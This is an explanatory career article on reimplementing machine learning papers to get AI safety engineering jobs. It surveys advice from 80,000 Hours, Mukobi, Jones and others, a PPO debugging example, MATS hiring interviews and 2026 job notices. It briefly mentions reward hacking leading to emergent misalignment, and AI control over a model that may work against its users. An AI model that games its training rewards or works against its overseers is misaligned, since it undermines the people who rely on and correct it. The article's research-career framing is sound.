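# Reimplementing machine learning papers to get a job in AI safety engineering

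## What the advice says and where it came from

Reimplementing machine learning papers is a way to train for engineering jobs in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from behaving in ways nobody intended. A learner picks a published paper, writes new code for its method from the description, and usually posts the code online where employers can read it. Career advisers and staff at AI companies have recommended some version of this since at least 2018, often to software engineers who want to change fields without first getting a PhD.

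The recommendation comes from career guides, hiring notices and interviews. None of the early guides and notices reports how many people followed the advice and got hired. They offer informed opinion and one detailed success story, and their authors disagree about whether reimplementing a paper is the right project.

### What a research engineer does

Most of the advice concerns research engineers, who build and run machine learning experiments, often on ideas that research scientists share or set. In Anthropic's job notice *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, online in March 2026, the work is to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments" and suits people who could call themselves both scientist and engineer. An older DeepMind notice, *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment*, lists typical activities: developing prototypes, proposing algorithms, designing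 experiments, running them at increasing scale, and analysing the results.

When DeepMind hired for two alignment teams in 2022, it placed research engineers between research scientists and software engineers. It expected research scientists to have a stronger record of papers than research engineers, and software engineers to be better at designing large systems and working on them with others. It also called the boundaries blurry, and pointed to a recent paper whose last author was a research engineer. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, says in *Software and tech skills* that many organisations have no clear line between safety researchers and engineers.

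The mix of skills varies by team. Engineers on one of the two DeepMind teams worked mainly with large language models, so experience with big shared codebases mattered. Many projects on the other team used smaller models, which were less of an engineering problem. Rohin Shah, who runs AGI safety at Google DeepMind, has since said in a podcast interview that building safety features into Gemini, the company's main AI model, means navigating hundreds of interacting constraints. Wiblin, summarizing the interview, says this increases demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research.

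Safety engineers work from papers because machine learning researchers publish their methods that way. A paper describes a method in prose and equations and reports how well it did, but some papers come without usable code. A safety team that wants to try the method on another model, compare its own idea against it, or check an alarming result has to get the method running first. Sometimes reproducing a result is itself the assignment. The duties for the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a UK government post with a deadline in June 2026, include experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. One example listed is "reproducing emergent misalignment from reward hacking", the finding that a model which learns to cheat on its training tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated ways.

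### Reimplementing, replicating and proving it

Reimplementing a published method means writing new code for it from the paper's description, whether or not the code reproduces all the reported numbers. Replicating a paper means repeating its experiments to see whether its results hold. Many writers use the two words interchangeably.

A person can replicate a paper without reimplementing it, by running the original code again and getting the same results. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, suggests roughly this to software engineers as one possible project. They would reproduce a single finding, add a small change and, if they have only about 20 hours, choose a paper whose code is ready to run. A person can also reimplement an algorithm without replicating the paper's results, by writing it from scratch and stopping once it learns a simple task. Daniel Ziegler, who moved from software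 engineering to OpenAI, drew the distinction in a comment printed with *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019). Ziegler thought that, besides fully replicating one paper, it might be worth roughly reimplementing several, "without trying to get the same performance as the paper".

Learners also need to prove their skill to employers. Someone who spends three weeks debugging an algorithm on a private laptop gains the skill but has no work to show an employer. The usual remedy is a portfolio of public work, such as code repositories and write-ups. A portfolio helps only if it works as a hiring signal, meaning that employers can use it to tell stronger applicants from weaker ones. If weak applicants can produce the same repository with little effort, it no longer works as a signal, even if its author learned a lot by making it.

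### From 2018 to 2023

Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at the research lab Google Brain, wrote *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) with the 80,000 Hours team. They advised learners to reimplement a few foundational algorithms from one subfield, and cited Ziegler, who joined OpenAI's safety team after about six weeks of such work. A year later, Ryan Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, told software engineers to start by spending a month trying to replicate one paper from the safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

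Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, set a different test in *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021). He asked whether the reader could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change that maintainers review before accepting) for a major machine learning library. In its 2022 hiring notice, DeepMind wrote that, as a rough test, it would probably want to interview a prospective research engineer who shared the team's interests and could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours. Gabriel Mukobi published his levelled study guide the same year, and 80,000 Hours published its review of technical safety careers in 2023.

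These sources draw on one another, so when several of them agree, they may be repeating a single opinion. Mukobi compiled his guide mostly from other career guides and from conversations, and his reading list for implementing papers includes Olsson's guide. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide that links to Jones's post. Its 2023 review includes DeepMind's test and one very close to Jones's, which it credits to a hiring manager at Anthropic. The review also draws in large part on a step-by-step guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith.

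### Mukobi's seven levels

Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) is the most structured version of the advice. Its form comes from role-playing games, with seven levels that each have an objective, goals for checking progress, and a choice of courses and readings.

| Level | Subject | Examples of what the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI safety fundamentals | Completes an introductory reading group; writes about one topic and gets feedback |
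| 2 | Software engineering | Solves basic problems in Python; keeps a project under version control; writes tests |
| 3 | Machine learning | Trains and evaluates a simple neural network on a standard task |
| 4 | Deep learning | Writes the core training algorithms from scratch; finishes one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each |
| 5 | Transformers | Writes a model such as GPT-2 from scratch and tests it |
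| 6 | Reimplementing papers | Reimplements the key contribution of five or more papers and evaluates the key results |
| 7 | Original experiments | Draws up five or more research questions; runs experiments and shares the results |

Mukobi's "very rough estimate" is that each level takes at least 100 to 200 hours, or 700 to 1,400 hours in all. At ten hours a week, that is about 16 to 32 months. About half the time goes on reading and watching and half on building, with more of the building towards the end.

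Reimplementation starts well before level six. At level four, the learner writes backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a network's weights, without a library, and begins a portfolio. At level five, the learner writes a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The learner can check it by loading an existing model's published weights into the new code and comparing the outputs with those of a trusted implementation. Level six adds recent research, and Mukobi thought that someone who had finished that level should already be applying for jobs.

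Mukobi's figure of 100 to 200 hours for five papers leaves 20 to 40 hours for each, minus the time spent learning how to read papers. DeepMind's test allowed a few hundred hours for one. Mukobi's figure is lower partly because he asked only for the key contribution and key results, and described his hours as minimums. Even so, a learner who budgets by his guide and then tries to match every number in a typical paper is likely to run out of time.

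Mukobi was involved with Stanford AI Alignment, a student group, and wrote the guide partly to sort out his own career plans. He told readers, "I am not yet an AI Safety Research Engineer", and said he had not done all the things on the list, only seen others recommend them. He rated his confidence as mid-to-high.

He also called the levels "kind of fake", since real learning involves going back to earlier material and skipping what no longer helps. He warned that following the guide alone would be extremely difficult, with a high chance of failure from lack of support rather than skill, and told learners to find a mentor and some people to study with. He advised against settling too early on a narrow niche, which employers might not need, and against skimming many areas without going deep. From level six onwards, he worried that a learner's research might help make AI systems more capable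 without making them safer, and he told anyone who suspected this of their own results to keep them private and ask a trusted safety researcher. This can conflict with building a public portfolio, though it would seldom apply to a method somebody else has already published.

### The 80,000 Hours reviews

80,000 Hours' 2023 review, *AI safety technical research*, covers the whole career, including doctorates and theoretical work, and has one short passage on replicating papers. The passage is meant for people who are in another job, are doing a degree, or think they need to learn more before switching. 80,000 Hours advises them to replicate some papers in whatever subfield they might want to join, and warns that this can be quite hard. Because they will later need to prove they did the work, it recommends uploading it to GitHub, a site for sharing code, or writing a blog on their progress.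 It also says that anyone thinking of spending a long time on this, "say, over 100 hours", should first get feedback on which papers to choose, perhaps from the lab or company they hope to join.

If a typical paper takes a few hundred hours to replicate, as DeepMind's test implies, a single full replication exceeds the 100-hour mark, so the time to ask for advice is before starting the first one.

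The passage is one item in a list of four. The others are experience in software or machine learning engineering, such as an internship; a more in-depth course in empirical safety research; and study of a subfield of deep learning. 80,000 Hours ranks paid work above all of these. It says the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job doing machine learning engineering, ideally at a leading AI company, and that the best ways to become a really good software engineer usually involve a job at a big technology company or a promising startup. Strong software engineers could apply for some safety roles now, even with no machine learning background. By this ranking, replicating papers is for people who cannot yet get such a job or leave their current one.

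The ranking was already in the first version, which 80,000 Hours also posted on the forum LessWrong. 80,000 Hours lists a 2024 update to the review, and the August 2026 copy still includes the passage on papers. This is weak evidence that 80,000 Hours endorsed the advice again, because the same copy still has salary figures from 2020 and introduces OpenAI as the maker of GPT-4. The passage doesn't mention AI tools that write code, although 80,000 Hours tells beginners to get used to them on its separate skills page.

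80,000 Hours' *Software engineering*, a career review that Benjamin Hilton posted in February 2022, recommends trying out the work through programming projects with other people and contributions to open-source software, which give practice with very large existing codebases. To get hired, it recommends practising interview questions, tailoring the résumé to the job and getting a referral from a friend if possible. It doesn't advise replicating papers or building a portfolio. It suggests that engineers with a choice of speciality consider distributed systems, numerical systems or security, which experienced engineers had suggested to Hilton. 80,000 Hours also thought that moving into a safety-related engineering role without explicit machine learning experience was easier than it had once believed.

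According to that review, people are ready to apply to the top AI safety companies if they could write a new feature or fix a bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work, which is the same test Jones gives. Jones is the first person Hilton thanked for help with the review, and Jones's post refers readers who cannot yet pass the test to 80,000 Hours' software engineering guide.

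80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), a list of 67 resources that its advisers often recommend, includes the technical research review, Mukobi's guide and Jones's post within a few lines of one another. Unlike the other two, Jones's post doesn't support reimplementing papers. Jones used a pull request to a major library as the test and counted being comfortable reading current research papers as a nice-to-have.

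DeepMind and Jones both asked what an applicant could do, and Jones's question included the word "hypothetically." Neither asked to see a finished project. The advice to put replicated papers on GitHub came from career advisers, including Carey and 80,000 Hours.

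## The case for reimplementing papers, and how to do it

People recommend reimplementing papers mostly because it is practice for the job. Daniel Ziegler, whose 2018 move to OpenAI is the best-documented case, said in the podcast episode *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that maybe 75% of what a machine learning researcher does is the same as what an engineer does: implementing new models, running experiments, tuning them and fixing bugs. His own job was to turn research scientists' ideas into working prototypes, and reimplementing a paper is much the same work with a stranger's idea. OpenAI also tested this skill in its interviews, where Ziegler said research engineer candidates had to write a lot of machine learning code.

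Reimplementing a paper is also a quick way to find out whether the work suits you. Ziegler suggested spending a couple of days trying to replicate one and noticing how painful it was. He knew good software engineers who did trials with OpenAI's safety team and decided that machine learning was too frustrating. Catherine Olsson, the other guest, liked projects with a clear finish, such as getting one particular algorithm to play Atari games. People who set out to "learn reinforcement learning" (training a system by trial and error, with rewards) can't tell when they are done.

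Employers have named the skill too. The clearest example is DeepMind, which didn't expect research engineers to have a PhD. Its 2022 test was to reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours, though passing led only to an interview. Rohin Shah, answering applicants' questions under the job notice, confirmed that the process included a coding interview and questions on maths, statistics and machine learning, some of which might require deriving a result on the spot. When an applicant halfway through six months of independent study asked whether to wait, Shah eventually advised applying immediately and asking for an interview three months later.

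Mukobi makes the broadest claim about employers. He talked with researchers or engineers at Redwood Research, Anthropic, Conjecture, Ought, the Center for AI Safety, Encultured AI and DeepMind, and wrote that all of them said being able to read a recent paper and implement it efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate and a good way to build useful skills. This is a single secondhand sentence from 2022, and Mukobi doesn't say how many people he talked with or whether any of them had hired someone on this basis. A finished repository also doesn't show how efficiently its owner worked, which was part of the ability they praised.

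### Ziegler's six weeks

At the start of 2018, Ziegler was a strong software engineer who knew only the basics of machine learning. He had taken leave from a Stanford PhD after two weeks. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare for a job there. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning, which Josh Achiam of the same team had compiled, and told him to read them and implement some. The list later became part of OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course with short reference implementations of the main algorithms.

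Ziegler and a housemate spent about six full-time weeks on it. According to the case study in Olsson's 80,000 Hours guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, they read 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it, or 40 to 60 hours in total. They spent most of the remaining time on code. They implemented DQN, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and A2C, PPO and DDPG, which train the agent's behaviour more directly. Each algorithm took 2 to 10 days, depending on how far they wanted to take it, and they worked on other things while experiments ran.

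They tried each algorithm on a very easy task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, before moving to harder ones, such as Atari games like Breakout. They had to choose the easy task carefully, because the pole task involves a long run of decisions and some algorithms struggle with that. Once an algorithm partly worked, they looked for remaining bugs before tuning its settings. They did this by rereading the code and tracking measurements such as the policy's entropy, which shows how random the agent's choices are. They stopped at a more or less working version of some algorithms, but kept working on PPO until it came close to the performance of OpenAI Baselines, the company's published code. OpenAI then interviewed and hired Ziegler.

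Ziegler's success is only one case, and he started with many advantages. He had a strong computer science background, research experience in another field, a partner to work with and enough money to spend a couple of months on the attempt. The head of the team he wanted to join had also told him what to study. Even so, he described his knowledge after the six weeks as "pretty shaky" and said he had got through the interviews despite gaps in some basics. He thought he had been lucky and expected that most people would need longer.

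At least one listener, Jun Shern Chan, copied him. Chan heard the podcast during the 2020 lockdown and worked through OpenAI's course for about 15 hours a week over six months, or 360 hours in total. Chan spent the first three months on prerequisites and the other three implementing algorithms, according to Chan's *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*. Chan later did research at the Center for AI Safety and joined Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models. But Chan had also been a senior research engineer at a self-driving car company, so neither case is much evidence of how well this approach works for people without an engineering background.

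### A bug that doesn't crash

PPO, the algorithm on which Ziegler spent extra effort, shows what there is to learn from debugging a paper. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to update an agent several times on the same batch of experience without changing its behaviour too much. For each action in the batch, the method uses two numbers. The ratio *r* is the probability that the updated policy would take the action, divided by the probability under the old policy that collected the data. The advantage *A* measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Training tries to maximise the average of this quantity:

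min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

The clip function keeps the ratio within a range set by ε. With ε at 0.2, which scored best in the paper's tests, any ratio above 1.2 counts as 1.2 and any below 0.8 counts as 0.8. This removes the reward for pushing the policy further once the ratio leaves that range.

Suppose an action turned out badly, with an advantage of −2, but the updated policy has become 1.5 times as likely to take it. This can happen because one network handles every situation, so a change that helps in some can hurt in others. The unclipped term is 1.5 × −2 = −3, and the clipped term is 1.2 × −2 = −2.4. The minimum is −3, which still depends on the ratio, so the next update pushes the probability of the bad action back down.

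Suppose a learner remembers the clipping but forgets the minimum. The code returns −2.4. Small changes in the ratio don't change that number, so the gradient (which determines how training adjusts the network) is zero, and this sample does nothing to correct the mistake. The program still runs, and the agent may even learn something. The code also gives the right answer for every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, including on the first update, when all the ratios are 1.

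A similar slip has got into print. In *Proximal Policy Gradient* (2020), the formula given for PPO takes the minimum of the two ratios first and multiplies by the advantage afterwards. Schulman and colleagues themselves misplaced a bracket when they repeated the formula in their experiments section, so the version to copy is the one in their section on the clipped objective. Working four cases by hand exposes both errors:

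| Ratio | Advantage | Correct value | Minimum left out | Advantage outside the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3 | **−2.4** | **−2.4** |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1 | **1.6** | 1 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | **−1** |

A learner who checks only the first row will find nothing wrong. To choose the other rows, the learner has to understand the purpose of the minimum, which is to leave out changes in the ratio that would make the objective look better and keep those that make it worse.

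It's hard to say how much leaving out the minimum would hurt performance, because Schulman and colleagues didn't report results for a version with the clipping but without the minimum. On seven simulated robotics tasks, their full method scored 0.82, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With no limit on the updates, the score was −0.39.

Ziegler's real bugs were just as hard to notice. He and his housemate lost a week because a TensorFlow function failed to pass gradients through one of its inputs, which disabled the term that was supposed to keep the agent exploring. They found the bug when they turned that term up as high as it would go and saw no effect. Later, their scores stayed well below those of Baselines until they copied exactly how its code prepared the Atari images, which made more difference than fixing their bugs.

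The example hasn't dated, either. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes PPO's clipped objective as its starting point.

### Choosing a paper

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher whose advice on replication is on Mukobi's reading list, tells beginners to pick the paper that will teach them the most and to start very simple. He would rather they choose a project that takes too little time than get stuck halfway, because the aim is to have finished work to show people. For someone new to machine learning, he suggests an ordinary image classification paper and advises against starting with reinforcement learning or alignment. He suggests aiming for results similar to the paper's and, if inexplicably stuck, emailing its authors specific questions, since they may have left out details or reported only their luckiest runs. The next step is to change something,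 such as by using a new dataset or making a small improvement.

Ziegler did the opposite and went straight into reinforcement learning. But he had a partner, trusted code to compare his own against, and a team leader who had recommended the subject. Ngo's order looks safer for someone working alone.

Olsson's guide advises choosing a subfield that matters to a lab you'd like to join, reading a few dozen of its key papers, and reimplementing a few of the algorithms they build on or cite most. Established algorithms are probably better for learning than safety papers at this stage. This conflicts somewhat with Carey's advice that software engineers start with a safety workshop paper. Olsson also advises emailing the team with a specific plan before starting. In the interview, she predicted that an insider would cut half of a typical plan. She had never implemented PPO, because none of her projects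 at Google Brain had needed it.

Having good existing code for the method helps a great deal. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that she had learned more from going through open-source implementations line by line than from papers, which often omit a trick that the result depends on. Ziegler agreed that reimplementing a paper is really hard with nothing concrete to compare against.

For level six, Mukobi's guide lists papers to implement, including a series on circuits inside neural networks, a method for editing facts stored in GPT models, two papers on learning from human preferences, and the list Ziegler used. A couple of the entries are surveys, which are useful to read but have no single method to implement.

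Parts of that list are dated compared with the current curriculum at ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London for people who want to do technical safety work. In its October 2026 course, the reinforcement learning week covers PPO and then methods for training language models, including GRPO, a newer relative of PPO. The listed topics don't include A2C or DDPG, two of Ziegler's algorithms. In the interpretability week, participants build GPT-2 and study language models, whereas the circuits series on Mukobi's list looked at image classifiers. Another week covers evaluations, which test what a model can and will do, and introduces AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against you. Mukobi's paper list has no section on evaluations or AI control.

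The human preferences papers hold up better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, then trained the agent on a reward learned from those comparisons. The Atari games and simulated robots look old now, but companies later used the same basic idea to train chatbots.

ARENA warns in its report on its summer 2026 course that leading safety techniques can become obsolete within months, so any list of recent papers will go stale quickly, but replication is still a recommended exercise. In ARENA's final week, participants pick a paper related to the course and replicate its results. Staff will support other projects but strongly encourage replication. The more recent forum guide *How to be an AI safety research engineer* also suggests replicating an interesting paper as a first project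 and seeing what problems come up.

### Rahtz's eight months

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes reimplementing the human preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues, a hard one, as a side project. He estimated that it would take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took eight.

Rahtz spent four times as long getting the code to work on a supposedly simple task as he did writing the first implementation. The system had two training loops, one for the agent and one for the network that predicted which clip a person would prefer, and he had forgotten to rescale the images going into the second loop. The predictor's accuracy looked fine. He found the problem after a couple of months, almost by accident, when he asked himself why an unrelated change had helped so much.

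He also spent about $850 on rented computers, partly for repeat runs, and used his university's machines for free. Near the end, he reran a job that had worked and found that the same settings succeeded only one time in three, depending on the random seed.

The working habits Rahtz developed along the way are probably the most useful part of his account. Trying the first idea that comes to mind makes sense when a test takes seconds, but it can waste a week when each test takes ten hours. He began to spend up to an hour listing possible causes of a problem before starting a run, and kept a detailed log of his reasoning and what he meant to learn from each run. Before launching one, he also asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If he wouldn't be very surprised, he fixed whatever he was worried about and asked again.

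Rahtz had wanted to get better at research, but by the end he felt that only his engineering had improved a lot. To improve both, he thought it might be better to find an interesting paper with clean code and try to extend it. For anyone who still wants to reproduce a paper, he recommends choosing one with few components.

### How long to allow

The published estimates look wildly inconsistent until you check what each one covers.

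| Source | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler | 2 to 10 days | One algorithm, from roughly working to close to the reference code, with two people |
| Mukobi | 100 to 200 hours | Key results of five or more papers, including learning how to read them |
| Olsson | At least 200 hours | Learning to implement and debug algorithms in general |
| Carey | 1 to 6 weeks full-time | Replicating one paper as a beginner |
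| DeepMind | A few hundred hours | Reproducing one typical paper |
| Rahtz | 8 months part-time | Reproducing one difficult paper |

At 40 hours a week, Carey's range is 40 to 240 hours. The low end matches the top of Mukobi's 20 to 40 hours per paper, and the high end is close to DeepMind's figure. Mukobi's hours also include reading, so the time left for code could be nearer 10 to 20 hours. That is enough to get a core technique running on a small task, which is about what Ziegler and his housemate managed in their shortest projects, but not enough to find missing details, repeat runs and match a paper's numbers. A reasonable plan is to do several papers at Mukobi's depth and take one of them much further, as Ziegler did with PPO. All these figures date from 2022 or earlier, before coding agents could do much of the work.

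Carey warned that someone who needs much more than six weeks, his upper limit, to reimplement a paper probably has to build up those skills before working in the field. He suggested applying for internships while reimplementing papers. He saw three months of filling a GitHub page with replications as a fallback for people who couldn't get an internship, an industry job or a place on a master's course, but he thought six months of replications was much more often the right choice than six months of maths.

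According to the published summary of his advice, replications are fine to share, though "they pad CVs but aren't of great interest otherwise". That is probably right for most replications, but Rahtz's is an exception. In 2020 the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley reworked Rahtz's code so that its own researchers could use it. He had reproduced a method that a safety group wanted to build on, and had published code good enough to start from.

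## The case for showing other work instead

The Berkeley researchers had to rework Rahtz's code before they could use it. Someone who reimplements a paper alone gets little practice writing code for other people or changing a large system that others wrote. Some people who hire for safety teams would rather see work on shared code, experience doing the job, or original research with a mentor who can vouch for it.

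### Jones's argument

In *AI safety needs great engineers*, Andy Jones writes that safety researchers could only predict what might go wrong with powerful AI until OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was weak, but it might already have some of the problems they expected in later systems, so they could start running experiments. Each project needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle code on that scale. In late 2021, a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and Jones had heard the same from several other organisations.

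He also thought the usual division of labour between researchers and engineers was breaking down. Many engineers expected researchers to write the interesting prototypes and hand them over to be cleaned up, so they applied for research jobs and did worse in the hiring process. With large models, even the prototype took serious engineering. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, while one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol its programs used to call one another. On its hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company still tells people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews.

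Jones listed what Anthropic's engineers had in common. All of them had been great software engineers before they moved into AI safety, and all were easy to get on with. Those were the only two firm requirements. The other common traits were:

- experience with distributed systems, which spread work over many computers
- experience with numerical systems
- caring and thinking a lot about AI safety
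- being comfortable reading current machine learning papers
- expertise in a speciality that is hard to find, such as security, infrastructure, data or social science

Several of the engineers had only one of these five traits, or none. Implementing papers wasn't on the list.

Jones liked his pull-request test because it resembled the work he and his colleagues did. He thought an engineer who could get a change into PyTorch, a major machine learning library, could probably get one into Anthropic's own code and should apply at once. The second half of the test was a thoughtful answer about AI and the future.

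Jones had less advice for people who didn't yet meet his standard. He had meant to write a companion post on how to reach it, but found the subject much harder than he expected. When a good developer with almost no machine learning asked how far off they were, he guessed a few months of full-time study, provided they already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability. So his post is a strong argument against good engineers spending six months on papers before applying, but he didn't compare ways of becoming a good engineer.

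One commenter complained that "great" was vague, and that an engineer could be great without being able to change an unfamiliar library quickly. Jones replied that he and several colleagues had tried to define the skill more exactly but had missed the point, because so much of it is tacit. Another commenter pointed out that you have to know a library and its shortcomings before you can propose a useful change, and suggested that safety teams publish a difficult practice problem or two instead. That seems right, since a strong engineer who has never used PyTorch can't easily tell whether they would pass Jones's test.

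Many people were trying to get in. Around the same time, Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety lab, had 500 applicants for a machine learning bootcamp that it had expanded from 20 places to 30. It told rejected applicants that many of them seemed very promising. Jones was short of engineers who were already very good, and training more beginners wouldn't quickly fix that.

### What a pull request tests

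Someone who reimplements PPO alone decides how to organise the code and understands every line. If they leave out the minimum, as in the previous section's example, nobody may notice.

Unlike reimplementing a paper, fixing a bug in PyTorch requires an engineer to find the fault in code they didn't write and work out what else depends on it. The fix has to pass the existing tests and work for people with different hardware and uses. A maintainer then reads it and may ask for a rewrite or reject it, since the maintainers will have to look after the new code for years. If they accept it, an employer can read the whole discussion and see how the applicant dealt with criticism, which a repository the applicant posted alone doesn't show.

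But an engineer can fix a library bug without reading a paper or training a model. The engineer can also often tell that the fix is right, because a test that used to fail now passes. Rahtz had no such test when the same settings worked only one time in three. He had to judge whether a bad result came from a bug, an unlucky run or a method that didn't work, and research engineers face that question constantly. Pull requests also vary widely in size. Some only correct a spelling mistake in the documentation, and Jones asked for a substantial one.

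### What hiring managers told MATS

The best recent evidence on how safety organisations choose people comes from MATS Research, which runs a fellowship pairing new researchers with mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman's report gives his impressions of the interviews, without counts.

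Organisations were mainly short of senior people who can supervise others. Each one can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so many organisations can't take on more juniors even when they have the money. They look for people who need little supervision and can contribute immediately. They also can't risk hiring mistakes, so they rely more on having worked with the candidate, or on a strong reference from a researcher whose judgement they trust, than on credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

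By that standard, a solo reimplementation is weak evidence, because nobody watched the applicant do it. A pull request is somewhat better, since at least one maintainer has dealt with its author. The interviewees also saw a gap in applicants' ability to navigate large production codebases, and MATS suggests that fellows practise by making pull requests to shared code.

MATS Research found that research roles at the leading AI companies are separate from the job of building safety measures into products. The companies fill the product roles mostly with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Outsiders can't practise this work at home, and neither replicating a paper nor doing a fellowship prepares them well for it.

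Research teams mostly wanted what MATS calls iterators, who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. This role is closest to what people practise when they reimplement papers. But the interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. They said senior engineers already got much more out of AI tools than juniors did, because seniors could recognise badly designed code that juniors often accepted. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can start entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

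MATS has an interest in some of these conclusions, since it found that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring and ended the report by asking for donations to its own fellowship. But it also reported the complaint that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Its forecasts deserve less trust than its account of current hiring. When a reader asked how well the 2024 edition had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked.

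### Job notices in 2026

Current job notices show what companies are willing to put in writing. Google DeepMind posted *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) in July. Anthropic's alignment notice was online in March, and a jobs site carried nearly the same text in June as *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026). OpenAI doesn't date its notices. Three of the four cited here are for safety roles: *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*; *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (a senior post); and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. The fourth, *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, is for a team that trains AI agents, but it's the only one with "research engineer" in the title.

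| Employer and role | Years of experience | Publications | Open-source work | Replications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety | 3, in software or machine learning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, alignment | "Significant", with no number | A plus | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, agent safety | No number | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
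| OpenAI, misalignment | 4 or more, in safety or security research | One way to show a research record | Another way to show it | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, frontier risk | 4 or more in research engineering, 2 or more in AI safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, frontier evals | No number | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of the six job listings mentions replications, and only one mentions open-source work, the evidence Jones prefers. The companies do want the skill behind open-source work, though. Anthropic counts experience with complex shared codebases as a plus, and OpenAI wants people for its misalignment role who are comfortable working on large ones.

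A self-taught applicant may have more trouble with two other criteria. Google DeepMind lists experience of working with research teams as a minimum qualification, and Anthropic looks for some experience of contributing to empirical AI research. Reimplementing a paper by yourself doesn't meet the first criterion and only arguably meets the second. For a role on safeguards against misuse and other severe risks, DeepMind (2026) was stricter, requiring at least five years of software development and preferring a PhD or publications.

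Anthropic's general hiring page is more encouraging. Anthropic tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumé. A good write-up of a replication could reasonably go there, especially if it found something the original paper missed.

Google DeepMind has changed what it tells applicants. In 2022, it included its paper-reproduction test in a list meant to reassure people who overestimated its requirements. In February 2025, it reused most of that list, including the lines about not needing a PhD or having read hundreds of posts on alignment, but left out the test. Farquhar and Shah (2026) also left it out of *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. They asked for people who take the risks from advanced AI seriously, start things themselves and work well in a team. They care mostly about how productive an engineer is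 with coding agents, and allow them in every engineering interview.

Google DeepMind hasn't explained why it dropped the test. It may have stopped thinking the test was useful, or just shortened the list. But the work can still be a large part of the job. In a 2025 post about a new team applying interpretability to its products, Google DeepMind expected a new hire to spend about half their time implementing existing methods.

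Job notices don't show who was hired or why. A company may ignore its own minimum for someone it likes, or get so many applicants above the minimum that meeting it does little to help. The MATS interviews have the same gap, since they record what managers said they valued rather than what happened to applicants. Jones described people Anthropic had hired, and Anthropic says about half its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience. But neither says what those people showed the company when they applied, or how they differed from rejected applicants.

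### Starting without a job or a mentor

The evidence that employers trust most is also the hardest for a newcomer to get.

| Kind of work | What an employer can learn from it | What it may not show | What a newcomer needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo reimplementation | Whether the applicant can turn a paper into working code | Teamwork, or work on a large system | A paper and a computer |
| Pull request to a major library | Whether they can change other people's code and get it through review | Reading papers and judging experiments | Knowledge of the library, and a maintainer's time |
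| Engineering job | How they perform over months, with a reference | Research ability, if the job involved none | A job offer |
| Original research with a mentor | Judgement and independence, with a reference that safety teams trust | Work on production code | A mentor who will take them |

A reference from a well-known safety researcher can be almost as hard for a beginner to get as the job itself. Some programmes try to help. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which had a cohort starting in July 2026, offers funding and mentorship "regardless of previous experience", according to Anthropic, and fellows work towards something they can publish. But applicants still have to get in. Anyone can start reimplementing a paper today, and the result gives them something specific to discuss when they apply for a fellowship or write to a possible mentor.

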